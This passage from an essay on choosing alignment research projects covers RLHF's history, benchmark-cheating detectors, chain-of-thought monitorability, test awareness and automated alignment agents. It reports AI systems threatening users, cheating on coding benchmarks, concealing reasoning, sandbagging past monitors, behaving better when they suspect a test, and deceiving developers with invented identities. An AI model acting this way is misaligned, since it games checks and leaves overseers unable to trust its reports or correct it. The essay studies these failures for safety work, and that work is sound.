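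Habryka thought the difference between RLHF and the next best method showed up in products. His example of a company using the next best method was Bing's Sydney, which threatened users in early 2023. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry to beat Google, had fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample conversations and skipped RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed the model was an early GPT-4. It is less clear whether the model had RLHF. A later magazine article, which relied mostly on Microsoft sources, described the company using RLHF, though possibly after the launch.

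Christiano thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. With so many differences, this one episode can't show what RLHF contributes. But much of this evidence is consistent with a commenter's guess that RLHF matters more for avoiding bad answers than for producing good ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers, so if the guess is right, the part of RLHF that helped everyday safety most also helped sales most.

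### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use RLHF as one stage among many. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how training after pretraining has changed. In 2022 and 2023, most developers followed InstructGPT's three steps. For Llama 2, Meta repeated them over several rounds, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta used a reward model only to pick the best answers, and did the rest with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO).

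DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without generating new answers for a reward model to score. In one comparison cited in *Large Language Models*, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and InstructGPT's algorithm 57%. Developers could therefore keep the human preferences but drop both the reinforcement learning and the reward model, the learned judge that Christiano expected debate to need.

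In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built around a different kind of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems, instead of using a model of human preferences to score them. An experimental version, R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for areas such as math and coding, then training a single general model to match them. Lambert and Timbers mostly cover models whose developers publish their methods, so it is harder to say how much OpenAI or Anthropic still rely on human ratings.

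Training on checkable answers improves skills directly, so it is more clearly capabilities work than RLHF. RLHF may have helped its development, since teams that had built RLHF already knew how to run reinforcement learning on large language models. The 2023 estimates were about ChatGPT and don't account for this possible effect. R1-Zero suggests that the method doesn't need human feedback, but nobody can say how quickly developers would have tried it if they had never done RLHF.

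### Whether researchers used the lead

The methods meant to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than Christiano had expected, and by his account they seem to have started working only after GPT-3. The useful part of the lead therefore began around early 2022, when GPT-3.5 finished training. If another team would have produced something like InstructGPT six to eighteen months later, safety researchers gained about that much useful time, rather than the five years since Christiano's team published its first version in 2017.

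The invented weights from the cheating-detector example give a rough comparison. They gave 10 points for a year of useful lead and subtracted 5 for each month that dangerous capabilities arrived earlier. A lead of six to eighteen months would be worth 5 to 15 points. Habryka's 8–16 weeks of acceleration, with half attributed to RLHF, would subtract about 5 to 9. Even with this critic's estimate of the harm, the net effect could be positive or negative, and doubling the monthly penalty would make most of the range negative. The lead also counts as a benefit only if researchers used the time.

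Some of what Christiano had hoped for did happen. By spring 2023, Anthropic had trained its Claude model with feedback from an AI system as well as from people, a simple form of using AI to help judge AI. Researchers had also begun to measure how badly people judge on their own. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Other researchers designed tasks that non-experts struggle to grade, to test ways of helping them.

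Debate has progressed more slowly and was mostly not ready to use by mid-2024. Developers have often trained on tasks that a program can check, which avoids the problem of judging hard answers but doesn't help with tasks that no program can check.

Studying RLHF's failures can also advance capabilities, as another commenter pointed out to Christiano. To create an example of an AI system that behaves well until it can take over its own reward, researchers might have to reward the system for exploring, which could also make it a more capable agent. Christiano thought researchers could avoid this by giving a weak system a weak overseer, so that the system has the same motive as a dangerous one without needing new abilities.

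### The limits of RLHF and what has changed

Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need a method other than RLHF. The tractable problems include unrepresentative raters. About half of OpenAI's raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Two studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause was unclear. A malicious rater could also plant a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave.

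The fundamental problems with RLHF mostly come from the limits of human judgment. People can't reliably evaluate work that is too hard for them, and a model that learns from approval benefits from misleading them. In one experiment, people watched a robotic hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. Money is another limit, since raters get through fewer conversations when the conversations are long.

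AI feedback has since made ratings much cheaper, but an AI judge can also be wrong or misled. In math and coding, automatic checks can replace human ratings, but models can exploit those checks, a problem Anthropic was still fixing in 2026. Casper and colleagues said RLHF had not prevented jailbreaks, but at least the best-known kinds have become harder.

Models also now work on their own for long periods, so human raters have much more to check than InstructGPT's contractors did when they compared single answers. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can test a long research report or a piece of strategic advice that way, so companies still have to train on somebody's opinion of it.

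## Applying the test to current work

A researcher can run the whole test on a planned project in an afternoon, in six steps.

1. Name the result. Say what people will be able to do if the project succeeds that they can't do now.
2. Name who else would produce it, and when. Give odds and dates, including the odds that nobody would.
3. Ask whether larger models fix the problem. Check whether the failure has shrunk in recent models, and whether scale or company training shrank it.
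4. Ask what people can do with the lead. A lead that nobody can use yet may be worth nothing.
5. Estimate the capability externality. Ask who would use the result to make models more capable, and how soon they would have managed without it.
6. Keep, change or drop the project. Changing it often means using the same skills on the part that nobody else will do.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

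The nonprofit's cheating detector would read the record of a coding agent's work and flag passes the agent did not earn. By September 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, had built something very similar. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 records of agents passing tasks on five benchmarks. One language model judged each pass, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another settled disagreements. They counted a pass as cheating only if the record showed how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this was relevant to the grade. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

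| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Cheating rose steeply as each company's models became more capable, then almost disappeared. Most of the drop came from agents no longer looking up the official fix in the project's version history. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, which could make it look more honest than it is. But Fable 5 had cheated on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the lower pass count doesn't explain most of the drop. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they didn't check that every model had the same access to the version history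 and the internet.

Other measurements also show no steady trend. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup. It estimated that the model could complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude 4.5 models never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. A developer's training and the setup of the test seem to matter at least as much as capability.

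AI companies pay for much of this work themselves. Besides Anthropic's review of its training environments, Luo and colleagues describe how Xiaomi uses an agent to search its environments for leaked answers, and how DeepSeek restricted network access after its agents looked for solutions outside the task. Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited 731 runs of a Claude model. A general detector from the nonprofit would therefore still arrive only slightly earlier than one from the companies, and it could advance AI capabilities a lot.

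Companies have less reason to compare cheating across rivals' models, or to keep repairing public benchmarks that they don't own. Repairs are harder than they look. Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to read protected material, and replaying the agent's commands no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts found a copy elsewhere. Companies may also neglect cheating on work that has no automatic check, such as a long research report. The nonprofit should change its project to one of these three problems.

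### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to tell from a model's internal computation when it is pursuing a goal it hasn't stated, but nobody can do this reliably yet. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that the field has taught people a lot about how models work but has produced few practical techniques for supervising them. Larger models won't solve the problem, because they have more inside them to explain.

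Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund much of this research, and grantmakers fund some of the rest. As with RLHF, companies are most likely to finish the parts that will soon be useful. For example, Anthropic's agents recently used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations while it writes, to produce training examples with less flattery. The same technique can also elicit more capable behavior from a model, so its side effect on capabilities is not negligible.

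In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead work on practical safety problems, measure its progress on test tasks, and use simple methods where they worked. This makes the practical work more likely to happen anyway and leaves fewer people working on complete reverse-engineering.

However, the team changed direction partly because it was disappointed with progress on the ambitious work, so the work may now be neglected because it is hopeless. Someone who wants to take it up should be able to say what they would do differently. One argument for persisting comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who compares the field to the early study of animals in the wild. Other scientists looked down on that work as unrigorous, but he thinks its observations eventually explained more than controlled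 experiments did. He expects observations of what goes on inside models to add up in the same way.

A company that needs a tool this year is most likely to skip the slow work of collecting findings with no immediate use, and of checking whether a tool would reveal a goal that nobody had planted for it to find. An outside group can do both on models whose parameters are public. The test therefore seems to favor dropping a project to build another steering method and keeping one that checks whether existing tools can find unknown goals.

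### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model plans to misbehave. According to Understanding AI, much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face break-in comes from text the agents wrote to themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this kind of oversight might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

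It has weakened since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected. Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra could solve math problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing anything down.

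In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. Both abilities are indirect measures of monitorability, and in some trials the models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia. Still, the default trend is toward less monitorability, so there is little reason to expect larger models to fix the problem.

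Companies have reasons both to keep a model's reasoning readable and to make it less so. OpenAI relies on reading its agents' reasoning to catch them misbehaving. But Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, in which information passes through some of the model's layers more than once before it writes the next piece of text. This can make a model cheaper to run for the same ability, and it lets the model do more thinking between words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the chain of computation in the company's current models is less than twice as long as in GPT-4. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power on every request.

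OpenAI itself studies the problem, so another paper measuring the decline would probably add little. But one company can't easily give up a profitable design while its rivals keep theirs. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, by their account, had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Whichever account is right, outsiders who want such commitments shouldn't count on people inside the companies to win them.

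Technical work can also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. The reward isn't based on a monitor's verdict, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. Getting such results early is useful because companies are choosing architectures now. The direct gain in capabilities seems small, although a company might be more willing to adopt an opaque design if it expected to restore monitorability later.

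Anyone who keeps such a project should measure whether overseers catch more, not only whether the text is easier to follow. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison included or why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning, but a model's plausible explanation of its actions can evidently mislead a reviewer.

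### Failures that users never see

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 80% of tests, testers will see misbehavior 0.4% of the time. If its successor suspects 95% of tests and is otherwise the same, testers will see it 0.1% of the time. The company could report a fourfold improvement even though nothing changed for users.

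The numbers above are invented, but models do react to tests. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found so much of this suspicion that it did not treat the model's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence in either direction.

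Visible failures have become less common. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to how it grades answers in reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, read the near-zero scores on particular tests as a sign that OpenAI was papering over specific problems. When the UK AI Security Institute simulated conditions like those behind the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code and invented identities to deceive developers. Astra often considered that this environment might be fake, so the result doesn't settle how it would act in a real one either.

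METR had anticipated the difficulty in June. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A real improvement would also lower the rate, so no one can tell from a falling score alone which has happened.

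OpenAI pays to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, and the British government pays for its institute's tests. Companies will probably keep looking for misbehavior their monitors can recognize, but not for evidence that the monitors fail, particularly just before a release. METR says outsiders can't settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval because it relied on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

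Many outside projects will therefore struggle at the fourth step of the test. If a group finds a new way to detect hidden misbehavior before others would have, the head start is of little use unless a company lets people try the method. A group without access could build tests that models can't tell apart from ordinary use, and develop them on models that anyone can download. It should also plan for companies that train on its tests until the scores improve, for example by keeping some tests private.

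### When agents can do the research

Many alignment projects try to reduce a failure that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026).

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or tool), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the team chose three to five benchmarks and a small model to improve. Four agents surveyed the existing research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about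 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

*share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. During the search, it also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, which is the check that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

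The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce a fix that carried over to others.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six proposals.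 The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

The cost may matter more than the result of the contest. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

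The team also tried something closer to a company's real work, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In 60 hours, the early version closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The released model's training had to cover much more than these ten failures.

This changes the second step of the test. Suppose a researcher needs six months to find a better way to reduce hallucination, and a company would set agents on the problem three months from now. If the agents find an equally good method in two days, the company has one almost three months before she does, so her work doesn't make a better method available any sooner. Anthropic has released the code, so the delay depends mainly on when someone decides to use it. The low cost also weakens forecasts based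 on incentives. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to work on power-seeking until the problem appeared in models, but a company that wouldn't assign a team to it might still spend $1,000 on agents.

Good measurements are then the scarce contribution. Someone who turns a vague worry into several varied benchmarks lets agents start working on it, which may bring a fix sooner than working on the fix directly would. A careless benchmark is also more dangerous than before, because agents can raise its score within days without removing the underlying failure.

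Agents are less useful when nobody can score the result. Chen and colleagues point to rare failures, and to failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, which make each experiment slow. They also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already applied agents to one part of scalable oversight, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, where the team could measure success.

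*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the work that remains after applying the test. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much a proxy, such as an honesty test, reveals about how a much more capable model will behave.

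Combining several pieces of evidence can create false confidence if they share a weakness. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.001%. If the tests always fail together, perhaps because the model recognizes tests, the chance is 10%. Agents that share training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and training them for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

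Companies will probably use AI agents for alignment research whatever outsiders do. They have less reason to fund slow checks of whether the agents' combined evidence supports a release, so work on those checks seems more likely to pass the test than work on another method for a known benchmark.

### Ngo's objection to sorting research

The fifth step assumes that people can separate a project's effect on safety from its effect on capabilities. Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes trouble.

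Ngo gives three reasons why it is hard to classify research as either alignment or capabilities. Good research connects ideas from different fields, often in ways nobody could have predicted, as when the study of the stars led to laws of motion on Earth. People who agree on a project's effects may also disagree on whether those effects are good, because they have different views of how AI might become dangerous. And most machine learning research improves performance on some narrow task, so it belongs in neither category. Ngo calls this applications research and thinks it makes many comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers misleading.

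He proposes asking two questions about the work itself. The first is whether it deals with a model's average behavior or its worst behavior, which may be rare and may appear only when the model predicts that nobody will notice. The second is whether it tries to make something work, describe behavior, or understand the thinking that produces the behavior. He calls the last two behaviorist and cognitivist science, after the schools of psychology. His examples are below, with "pessimistic-case" as a midpoint between average and worst.

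| | Engineering | Behaviorist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| Pessimistic-case | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Worst-case | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

Ngo would reserve the term "alignment research" for work near the bottom right and "capabilities research" for work near the top left. He accepts that the exact placement of each field is subjective.

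A researcher who reviewed the post agreed with the direction but proposed different axes. The reviewer preferred to ask whether research explains the mechanism, because work that looks inside a model can still be shallow, for instance if it only shows that adjusting some setting raises a score. The reviewer replaced the distinction between worst-case and average-case with one between robust methods, which people need when they can't tolerate a single failure, and fragile methods, which they can repair after each failure. The reviewer also wanted research to make precise claims and to study people as well as AI, since people are often confused about their own preferences.

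These axes are easier to apply than a forecast of consequences. They also partly predict what companies will neglect, because customers mostly experience average behavior and a product can work without anyone understanding why. Adversarial robustness is an exception, since it is in the worst-case row but companies fund it anyway. The axes also ignore feasibility, so a researcher who only tried to move toward the bottom right would end up in agent foundations whether or not the problem could be solved.

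Other researchers prefer work that improves safety and capabilities together. Ouyang and colleagues' point about the alignment tax supports this approach, since developers readily adopt a method that also makes a better product. Christiano's defense of RLHF does too, because he thinks people learn to align AI systems by making them useful. Ngo's own first reason also fits this approach. If major discoveries tend to help with everything, someone who avoids all work with commercial value may also miss the discoveries that matter most for safety.

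The reviewer answers that work at the average-case, surface-level end is often enough to advance capabilities but probably not enough to solve alignment. The test also accounts for companies being most likely to fund work that improves both. Suppose such a method has a 90% chance of adoption but a lead of only three months, while a method that makes models slower has a 20% chance of adoption and a lead of four years. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the lead gives about 0.2 years for the first method and 0.8 for the second. If the second method's chance of adoption falls to 5%, the two are about equal. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the disagreement is about how often companies will accept a safety method that costs money or slows their models. OpenAI's spending on monitoring after the summer's incidents shows that they sometimes will.

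### Mistakes in using the test

Someone who has spent two years on a project strongly wants it to pass. They can easily conclude that it does, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, and a small change in the estimated odds can reverse the answer.

As a precaution, a researcher can write down before starting who else she thinks would produce the result, by what date, and which company announcement would make her stop. Chen and colleagues similarly made each agent describe its method and reasons before training, then froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. It also helps to ask someone who would prefer her to work on something else for the odds that the result would happen anyway.

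The test can also reward obscurity, since a researcher can avoid competitors by choosing a question that interests nobody or by describing an ordinary project in unusual terms. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues had some agents pursue only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored higher for novelty, with 64 instead of 39 for sycophancy and 66 instead of 42 for power-seeking. In simulated audits, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two runs can't show how often novelty helps, but they do show that a method nobody else would have tried can be worse than the usual one.

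People may also mistake a pass for proof that the work is important. A project that would certainly not happen otherwise and has no capability externality can still make no difference, because the failure it prevents is trivial or because nobody will use the result. So the first step is to name something that people will be able to do. A funder learns little from a goal like "understand deception better", which is hard to fail, but anyone can check whether a project has met the goal "detect a lie in a model that knows it is being watched".
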